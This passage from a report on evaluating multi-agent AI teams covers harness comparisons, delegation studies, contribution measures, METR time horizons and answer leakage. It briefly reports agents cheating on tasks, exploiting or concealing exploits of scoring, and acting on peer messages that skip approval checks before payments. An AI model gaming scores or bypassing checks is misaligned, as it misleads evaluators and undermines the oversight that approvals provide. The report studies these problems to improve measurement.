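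This is strong evidence that a harness can greatly improve a team's performance without any new training. However, the four-hour scores partly measure speed. Every combination eventually scored 100% with the new harness, but with the old one, the Fable 5 combination also reached 100% and the Opus 4.8 combination reached 97%. For those two, the new harness mainly helped the agents produce a correct program sooner and with far less code.

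The harness also changed how much the choice of model mattered. After four hours, the gap between the best and worst combinations was 66 points with the old harness and 12 with the new one. Comparing models in the old harness would have partly measured how well they handled its faults. Similarly, training might appear to teach teamwork when it has only taught a model to avoid one harness's problems. Adding a second harness to the factorial experiment would reveal this, but it would require running eight systems instead of four.

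The new runs cost from $1,339, for Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5, to $10,565, for GPT-5.5 in both roles. These runs used different models, so the range isn't evidence that the new harness is cheaper. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes the difference in worker costs almost entirely to price. But it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion. This 5.7-fold difference accounts for most of the 7.9-fold difference in total cost.

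Lin acknowledges several limits. The agents chose their own strategies, and some scored low for hours while building broad foundations, then improved sharply late in the run, so the trends are more informative than the score at any one moment. Cursor did not test every pairing of planner and worker. It used GPT-5.5 instead of its intended choice, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol fell into runaway loops and there was no time to adjust the prompts. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, but graded those runs only informally, so they can't show how the cheaper workers affected the results.

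Cursor changed many parts of the harness at once. It added a new system for tracking changes, a neutral agent to settle conflicts, shared design documents, several kinds of reviewer and a notebook that the agents maintain for each other. Without ablations, we can't tell which of these changes mattered. Cursor also chose SQLite as the test task because the old harness had struggled with it, and choosing a task for that reason tends to make any replacement look good.

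### Cohere's coding teams

In an October 2026 study, Samway and colleagues at Cohere Labs varied the parts of a harness one at a time, which makes causes easier to identify. They ran three GPT-5.6 models, from the strong Sol through Terra to the cheap Luna, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, in which agents must rebuild a program from its behaviour. The all-Sol teams that outscored a single Sol agent cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer.

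The researchers told the lead agent to delegate either one stage of the work (planning, writing code or checking it) or all three. The lead did any remaining stages itself. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is the average of three runs in which the lead waited for its subagents to finish.

| Work delegated by a Sol lead | Score with Sol subagents | Cost per task | Score with Luna subagents | Cost per task |
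|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | $0.38 | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Planning | 0.634 | $1.12 | 0.601 | $0.40 |
| Writing code | 0.596 | $0.78 | 0.564 | $0.43 |
| Checking | 0.600 | $1.07 | 0.587 | $0.44 |
| All three | 0.631 | $2.29 | 0.569 | $0.52 |

Delegating only the planning worked as well as delegating everything and cost half as much. Cheap Luna subagents also helped with planning, for about 2 cents more per task than Sol alone. When the Luna subagents wrote the code, the score was lower and the cost higher than with Sol alone.

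The planning subagents mostly investigate, running the original program with different inputs and reporting what it does, while the lead decides how to build the new one. Each subagent ran the original about seven times regardless of how many subagents there were, so 16 returned far more information than two. With 16 Luna planners, a team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Additional code writers brought no new information and divided the same plan into smaller pieces. The share of edits made by Luna, the weaker model, grew from 54% with two subagents to 85% with 16.

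The study also includes a complete factorial experiment, but it varies the instructions instead of the training. The brief instructions explained only how to delegate without conflicts, while the detailed ones set out all three stages.

| Instructions | Sol alone | Team, lead waits | Team, lead keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.521 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Detailed | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.632 |

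The detailed instructions raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points. They raised the score by only 1.3 points for the team whose lead waited for its subagents, an interaction of −4.3. For the team whose lead kept working, they raised it by 7.3 points, an interaction of +1.7. A lead that kept working often acted on partial results or finished before its subagents did, and the detailed instructions told it to collect every report first. Whether the lead waits can therefore reverse the sign of the interaction, and the same could happen in an experiment on training.

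The study's main limitation is that Samway and colleagues did not match budgets. They instead measured the extra score per extra dollar, which helps decide how to spend money on a team but doesn't show that a team is the best use of that money. All the GPT-5.6 agents worked at medium reasoning effort, and a single Sol agent with another 74 cents to spend might have matched the Sol planners. The advantage of planning is also specific to tasks like these, and it disappeared on Commit0, which already gives agents most of the plan.

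Other models behaved very differently in the same harness. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 started an average of 0.3 subagents per task with the brief instructions and at most 1.3 with the detailed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 started 4.8 with the detailed instructions and scored 4 points lower than it did alone. Claude Opus 4.8 delegated and gained 5.9 points, at 2.3 times the cost. A tool for sending messages made no clear difference to teams of Sol agents but lowered the score of Luna teams by up to 7.1 points. About half of the Luna subagents' attempts to use it failed.

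These differences affect how to interpret the interaction between training and access to subagents. A model like Opus 4.7 would score about the same with and without access because it rarely starts any subagents. If training taught it to delegate, the interaction would reflect both starting subagents more often and using them better. Recording how many subagents each system starts, and explicitly instructing the untrained model to delegate, would help separate these two effects.

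## Checking whether the agents really divided the work

A team can earn a high score without dividing the work usefully. The orchestrator may do the whole task itself and ignore its subagents' reports, or several subagents may do the same job. The number of subagents doesn't show whether they divided the work well, because an orchestrator can start many of them without a sensible plan, a failure Moonshot AI calls spurious parallelism. Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* that scores on single-agent benchmarks don't reveal redundant work. An evaluator has to look for it in the run record.

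### Five measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output used | Facts in a subagent's report that reach the final result, divided by all facts in the report | A report that rules out a possibility may leave no trace in the result |
| Duplicated work | Tool calls that repeat another subagent's call, divided by all the subagents' calls | Deliberate double-checking looks like waste |
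| Overlap in time | Total working time of all subagents, divided by the time from the first start to the last finish | Useless work counts as much as useful work |
| Influential messages | Share of messages that change the recipient's next action | Actions also vary by chance, and a change can be for the worse |
| Loss when withheld | Score with every subagent's result, minus the score without one of them | Two subagents with the same result hide each other's contribution |

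The first three need only the run record. For the other two, the evaluator has to run part of the task again.

*ClawTrace* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates rough versions of the first two. It estimates how much of a subagent's report the orchestrator used by dividing the number of different words that appear in both the report and the final answer by the number that appear in either. If a report contains 300 different words, the final answer contains 100 and they share 30, the result is 30/370, or 8%, although 30% of the answer's words also appear in the report. A long report therefore gets a low figure even if the answer depends on it. Yuan and colleagues have not validated this measure, because none of their 50 runs started a subagent. Comparing the facts in the two texts is slower but makes more sense for most tasks.

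To find duplicated work, the software looks for calls to the same tool with inputs, such as search terms or file names, that are at least 80% similar. In an audit of ten run records, all eight groups of calls it flagged were real repeats, and it found about 80% of the repeats in the records. These were cases of one agent repeating its own calls, but an evaluator of a team has to compare calls by different subagents. Two subagents may also word their searches differently and open the same pages, so the evaluator should compare the pages too.

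*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* suggests also reporting protocol overhead, the share of tokens used for orchestration, messages and managing tools. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an extreme case in which researchers gave 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a civilisation in the game. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. They would look busy on any count of messages or of agents working at once.

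### A run with five subagents

Suppose a task asks for a table of 12 figures, four for each of three companies. The orchestrator starts five subagents at the same time and waits for all of them to finish.

| Subagent | Subject | Minutes | Figures that match the final table | Loss when withheld | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Company B | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
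| 3 | Company C | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Company C | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | History of the industry | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final table is complete, so the team scores 12 out of 12. But subagents 3 and 4 found the same four figures, and the orchestrator ignored subagent 5. If we count subagents 3 and 4 as one, only three of the five subagents made a distinct contribution.

The table needed only 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 minutes of work, which one agent could have done in 45 minutes. The team took 20 minutes, so the speed-up was 2.25. The subagents did 80 minutes of work in total, so on average four of them were working at any moment, but a fourfold speed-up would be an overestimate because the 80 minutes include work that the table didn't need. Without subagents 4 and 5, the team would have produced the same table just as quickly with 44% less subagent time.

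When the evaluator withholds one result at a time, only subagents 1 and 2 appear to have contributed. Subagents 3 and 4 each show a loss of zero because they supply the same four figures. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) discusses this weakness. One remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. The evaluator imagines adding the results one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each result adds to the score. Subagent 3 adds four figures in the half of the orders where it comes before subagent 4 and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2. The five Shapley values add up to the full score of 12, while the losses in the table add up to only 8.

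*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) found this problem in practice when it tested teams on the office tasks in WorkBench, where two agents had the same role. Withholding one agent at a time gave almost no credit to most of the team, although Shapley values showed that these agents did contribute in smaller groups. But Shapley values take a lot of computation, since five subagents have 32 possible combinations and each may need several runs. In the paper's experiments, removing one agent at a time used between a half and a twelfth as many tokens as computing Shapley values, and it usually ranked the agents similarly when one of them was indispensable. A compromise that needs fewer runs than Shapley values is to withhold one result at a time, and then to withhold together any results that the duplication measure has flagged. In the example, withholding results 3 and 4 together loses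 four figures, which reveals the contribution that withholding them separately missed.

### Replaying a step with and without a message

Removing a subagent from the start of a run can change what every other agent reads and does. To measure the value of one message or report, an evaluator should instead keep everything before it fixed and change only whether the recipient gets it.

In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) did this with teams of four agents, all running on the same model, and repeated the experiment with four different models. Three agents worked first and produced a recommendation. The fourth then chose one action, such as checking for an approval before making a payment. Zhu kept the earlier work fixed and gave the fourth agent the real message, no message, or a placebo in the same format but with no useful content. On ordinary tasks, the fourth agent succeeded 96.5% of the time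 with the real message, 65.9% with the placebo and 55.9% with no message. Without the placebo, the whole 41-point gain would seem to come from the message's content, but 10 of those points came from receiving any message at all.

Real messages also did harm. In versions of the tasks where acting at once broke a rule, violations rose from 5.0% with the placebo to 21.4% with the real message. In a follow-up experiment, nearly all violations occurred when the message recommended acting without a check. So even when a message changes another agent's action, the evaluator still has to find out whether the change improved the result.

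If an agent's action changes once after a message is altered, that is weak evidence even that the message influenced the agent. When Zhu reran 192 unchanged prompts two more times each, the action changed in 14 cases, or 7.3%. The evaluator should replay each step many times with each version of the message and compare how often the agent takes each action. Zhu's tasks were artificial, with a single choice between three actions, and the variation could be much larger when an agent writes its own search terms or code.

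Asking a language model what would have happened without a particular agent would take less compute than rerunning the task. Lu and colleagues tried this on PlanCraft, the Minecraft crafting test, and the model's predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions that the team would succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

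Jiang and colleagues only have the model trace each scored point in the final answer back through the record to the agents that supplied it. A formula then computes Shapley values without any reruns. On medical questions with three agents, this used 86% fewer model calls than testing every combination and ranked the agents similarly. But the method can miss duplicated work. When two agents both suggested that a patient's ulcers were leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, it credited only one of them. It also gave almost no credit to agents that only formatted the final answer, though errors inserted at that stage made the score drop sharply. An orchestrator that combines the agents' reports can spoil good work in the same way, so a low Shapley value doesn't mean that an agent is unimportant.

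### Anthropic's game-building experiment

Similar measures work for teams that share code. In August 2026 Anthropic reported asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models with three kinds of instruction and found that the instructions made little difference. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, such as programming or play-testing, and the third made one agent the chief executive, who assigned work to the rest.

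Anthropic tracked two figures. One was the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main version of the game. The other, "code sharing", was the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, with more weight on the files where the agent had written most itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another, its code sharing is

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.23.

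| Models | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large teams | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Low: the typical agent kept to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the teams completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. A count of proposed changes would have made these teams look very productive. In the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams, agents avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of each other's files, which Anthropic regards as hardly working together. That may be too harsh, since a good plan often gives each agent its own files. Low code sharing is a problem only if the separate parts don't fit together, and the amount of sharing doesn't show whether they do.

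All the games were bad, including Sonnet 5's. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction. Good coordination figures therefore don't prove that the team produced anything worth having. Without a quality score for each game, we also can't tell whether better coordination led to better games. The fall in merge conflicts after Cursor changed its harness suggests that the merged share depends on the harness as well as the model.

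### Facts that only one agent holds

Dividing a task also divides the information. If an orchestrator gives each subagent a different set of documents, the right answer may depend on combining details that no subagent recognises as important. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this problem in groups of people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong choice, while the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the group's members.

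*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a town across a bridge and a town through a tunnel have shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the hill is the right choice, but the agents can work this out only if they mention what they each know.

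Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates or properties. Over 400 discussions per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Tossing one coin for the whole group would be right 50% of the time, so groups of every model except Mythos 5 did worse than chance.

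Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 15 models from other developers on 65 tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a decisive fact once someone had mentioned it, but they tended to discuss what everyone already knew. Larger groups did worse, and a simple set of rules for sharing information helped substantially. Human groups had the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

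These tasks are deliberately misleading, and the agents don't know that the others hold different facts. An orchestrator that has handed out the documents knows that its subagents hold different facts and can ask them for details, so the low scores point to a possible problem but don't predict how trained orchestrators will perform. An evaluator can test for the problem by planting a few decisive facts in different documents and tracing each one through the run record. If a fact appears in a subagent's tool results but not in its report, the subagent left it out. If it appears in the report but not in the answer, the orchestrator failed to use it.

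### Copies of one model as workers

Subagents are usually copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic asked another group of agents, which could talk to each other, to each create something impressive. Over half still built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, and the agents hit similar failures. In a third experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity and all flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

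This weakens the case for counting ten copies as ten independent workers. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. If *N* agents estimate the same quantity and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than two.

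Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They count "effective channels", where two agents that reason almost identically count as one. In their experiments, two different agents matched or beat 16 identical ones. They tested small, older models that voted or debated on short questions, so the exact ratio probably doesn't apply to current agents. Varying only the agents' instructions, by giving them different personas, also raised the accuracy of votes by 0.8 to 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems and a set of science questions.

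Similarity between copies matters less when an orchestrator gives each one a different job, because the agents then work from different material. It matters most when copies choose their own work or check each other's. In the example with five subagents, subagents 3 and 4 agreeing is only weak evidence that company C's figures are right, since two copies may misread the same table in the same way.

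### Causes and reasons missing from the record

A run record contains only the choices the agents made, so if an orchestrator started a subagent and succeeded, the record can't show whether it would have succeeded without one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that even many records can't settle this unless they include both choices from the same point, as Liu and colleagues' training runs did, or the evaluator makes strong assumptions. Orchestrators probably delegate more on harder tasks, so simply comparing runs with and without subagents could make delegation look harmful when it helps.

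The record also omits any reason that doesn't appear in the model's output. An orchestrator may ignore a report because it judged the report wrong, it already had the answer, or the harness had removed the report from its context. The evaluator can check for removal by reading the prompt, but can't reliably tell the other two causes apart. A reason that does appear in the output isn't conclusive either, because a model's explanation may omit what actually influenced it, and some services return only part of the model's reasoning.

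A report that seems to have been ignored can still have affected what the orchestrator did. If a subagent searches an archive and finds nothing, its report may add nothing to the final answer but still be the reason the orchestrator stopped searching there. Before counting that subagent's work as wasted, an evaluator should replay the orchestrator's next step without the report and check whether it sends another subagent to the same archive.

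## Measuring how long a chain of steps agents can complete

However well a team divides a task, some steps have to run one after another, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Tests of single steps are a poor measure of how often agents complete such a chain. If each step is independent, an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a 100-step chain about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the chain about 90% of the time. Most benchmarks could not detect the 0.9-point gap on single steps, but it becomes a gap of over 50 points on the chain.

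This calculation treats every error as final, but an agent that runs tests and reads the results can often repair its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so it completes the chain 90% of the time. The calculation can also overestimate success, because an unnoticed error, such as a wrong data format, makes later errors more likely. An evaluator therefore can't calculate an agent's performance on long tasks from its performance on single steps, and has to test it on whole tasks of different lengths.

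### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the most widely used measure of this kind, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and attributed the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

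In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so a task that two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours counts as a 4-hour task. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers rescore any runs in which the agent cheated.

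The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. It is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^β = 0.25, so

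80% horizon = *h* · 0.25^(1/β).

METR initially estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. The resulting curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

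### The newest estimates and their error ranges

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first three rows below come from that recalculation, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures in the fourth.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
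| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5–66 |

The intervals widen because estimating the curve's position requires failures as well as successes, and the best models failed few of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

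When METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the updated task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is more than twice the old set's 16-hour limit, so this estimate depends heavily on the new long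 tasks. Its confidence interval and the number of those tasks that people completed are worth checking before citing it.

The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, and a reported horizon 20% above a rival's is very weak evidence that the model can complete longer tasks.

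Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

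In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. The measure's tasks also require little background knowledge, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

### Ord's constant failure rate

In 2025 Toby Ord, who later estimated λ for teams of agents, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task requires. If *r* is this failure rate, then

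chance of success = e^(−*rt*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* = ln 2 / *r*.

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. It is also the continuous version of the 100-step calculation. An agent succeeds on 25% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12.5% of tasks three times as long. To find the horizon for any success rate *p*, set the chance of success to *p* and solve for *t*:

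horizon at *p* = *h* · ln(1/*p*) / ln 2.

For 80% success, this gives a horizon that is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, it gives 0.01005/0.693, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

Ord's model fitted METR's early data well, but it overestimates the 80% horizons of several later AI models. The table uses METR's figures from before the tasks changed in January. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

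| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon reported | Reported 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |

Success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, including on real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the rate for the longer tasks should have been about 21%.

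One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent, as GPT-5's mixed results suggest. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its overall 50% horizon is 118 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Recovery from errors could also produce the pattern if agents recover better on long tasks, where they have more time to notice a mistake.

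Some of the mismatch may come from the method. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so better performance on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. The three reported 80% horizons also lie in the range where Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length, which makes them hard to estimate precisely.

Estimates at higher success rates depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's logistic curve gives 7 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons and estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of those tasks would have to be free of faults, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of them were broken.

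### Total work and the longest chain

A task with 100 hours of work doesn't necessarily test whether an agent can complete a 100-hour chain of steps. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its long tasks are meant to be hard to divide this way, like debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

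The difference matters most when a verifier can check each part. Suppose Ord's model applies to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and every part of a 100-hour task must succeed.

| Structure of the task | Longest dependent chain | Success with one attempt per part | Success with up to three attempts per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent parts of 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.1% | 97% |
| 10 independent parts of 10 hours | 10 hours | 0.1% | 26% |
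| One part of 100 hours | 100 hours | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The structure makes no difference when agents get one attempt per part, but three attempts make the first task easy because each failure loses only an hour's work. A failure anywhere in the 100-hour chain means starting again. A team could do the first task in the time one agent needs for a few of its parts, but this would not show a 100-hour horizon, because no member would have to manage more than an hour of dependent work.

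Evaluators should therefore report the longest dependent chain, measured in human time on the task graph, beside the total human time. For the small piece of software used earlier to explain task graphs, these are 70 and 120 minutes. Evaluators should also record where the agent can check its work. If a verifier could check the result of every hour in the 100-hour chain, the agent could repeat only the hour that failed, and its chance of success would again be 97%. A count of steps can't replace the length of the chain, because parallel subagents can share the steps. Moonshot AI, for example, allows its K2.6 swarm 4,000 steps across up to 300 subagents.

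A team might still complete a longer chain than a single agent, for instance if a second agent catches errors or each new subagent starts with a clean context. To find out, an evaluator could test both on strictly sequential tasks of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 hours, with equal budgets, and fit a separate curve to each. If the team is ten times as fast on independent parts but has the same 50% horizon on sequential tasks, then using a team speeds up the work but doesn't extend the chain of steps the agents can complete.

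METR's original results don't show how well agents divide tasks and work in parallel, because none of the tasks involved working with other agents. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement of this in *Against the METR graph*, as part of a broader argument that the tasks are too artificial. METR also points out that most months-long human projects require collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean for an agent tested only on self-contained tasks.

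### Partial credit and repeated success

The scoring rule can change how long a chain of steps an agent appears able to complete. As with WideSearch's tables, an agent that gets nearly every part right may still rarely complete a whole task. All-or-nothing scoring suits tasks where one error makes the result useless, while partial credit is more informative when an imperfect result is still useful, such as a table with one wrong cell.

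An all-or-nothing score can hide large differences between systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real work tasks. On that result alone, the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities look no better than the other four. For sequential tasks, a useful compromise is to report both the share of chains completed and how far each run got before its first unrepaired error.

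METR has also developed a graded measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, a difference that a 2% pass mark would have hidden. The human cost is very uncertain, so the dollar figures are rough.

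Evaluators must also decide whether an agent needs to succeed once or every time. With a good verifier, a user needs only one success, which pass@k measures. Without one, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is more relevant. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate is

chance that all *k* succeed = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight successes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, this is 56/120, or 47%.

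Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose one succeeds half the time on every task of that length. The other, like GPT-5, always succeeds on a third of those tasks and always fails on another third. We assume it succeeds half the time on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in six attempts | Six successes in six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
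| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Depends on the task | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The first agent is more useful to someone who can check its work and try again, and the second to someone who can't but knows which tasks it handles reliably.

Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions with text and images, including one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the benchmark measures whether models can solve such questions, and slight variations of them, every time. In the technical report, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right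 across repeated tries and close variants.

Random slips alone could produce a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets five independent tries all right only 86% of the time. But the stricter score combines random slips with sensitivity to wording, so it doesn't show how often a model would contradict itself on an identical question. The exam also tests single answers rather than chains of actions. Its questions came from a set that some model had already got wrong, so most steps in ordinary work are probably easier.

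Even so, small error rates add up when an orchestrator relies on many subagents. If ten subagents each answer one such question with 97% accuracy, all ten are right only 74% of the time. Asking each question twice and comparing the answers would catch some random errors, but not those that copies of one model share.

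## Ruling out leaked answers and testing on real work

All the measures so far rely on agents earning their scores by doing the task. But an agent can also score well if its training data contained the answer, if it found the answer during the test, or if it exploited the scoring.

| Source of the unearned score | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Write new tasks after training has ended, and keep them private | New tasks that closely resemble old ones |
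| Answers found during the test | Block the pages that contain them, or log every page the agents open | Copies on sites that nobody has listed |
| Exploited scoring | Hide the tests from the agents and review the run records | Exploits that look like ordinary work, or that an agent conceals |

These three problems distort comparisons in different ways. If the training data contained an answer, a single agent and a team running the same model will both tend to get the question right, so that question can't be used to tell them apart. If the answer is on the web, the team is more likely to find it because more agents are searching. When one model is compared before and after training, any of the three problems can look like a gain from training.

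### Answers in the training data

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for school students, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the score. Students sat the exam in February 2025, and the model's training data included public web pages up to May 2025.

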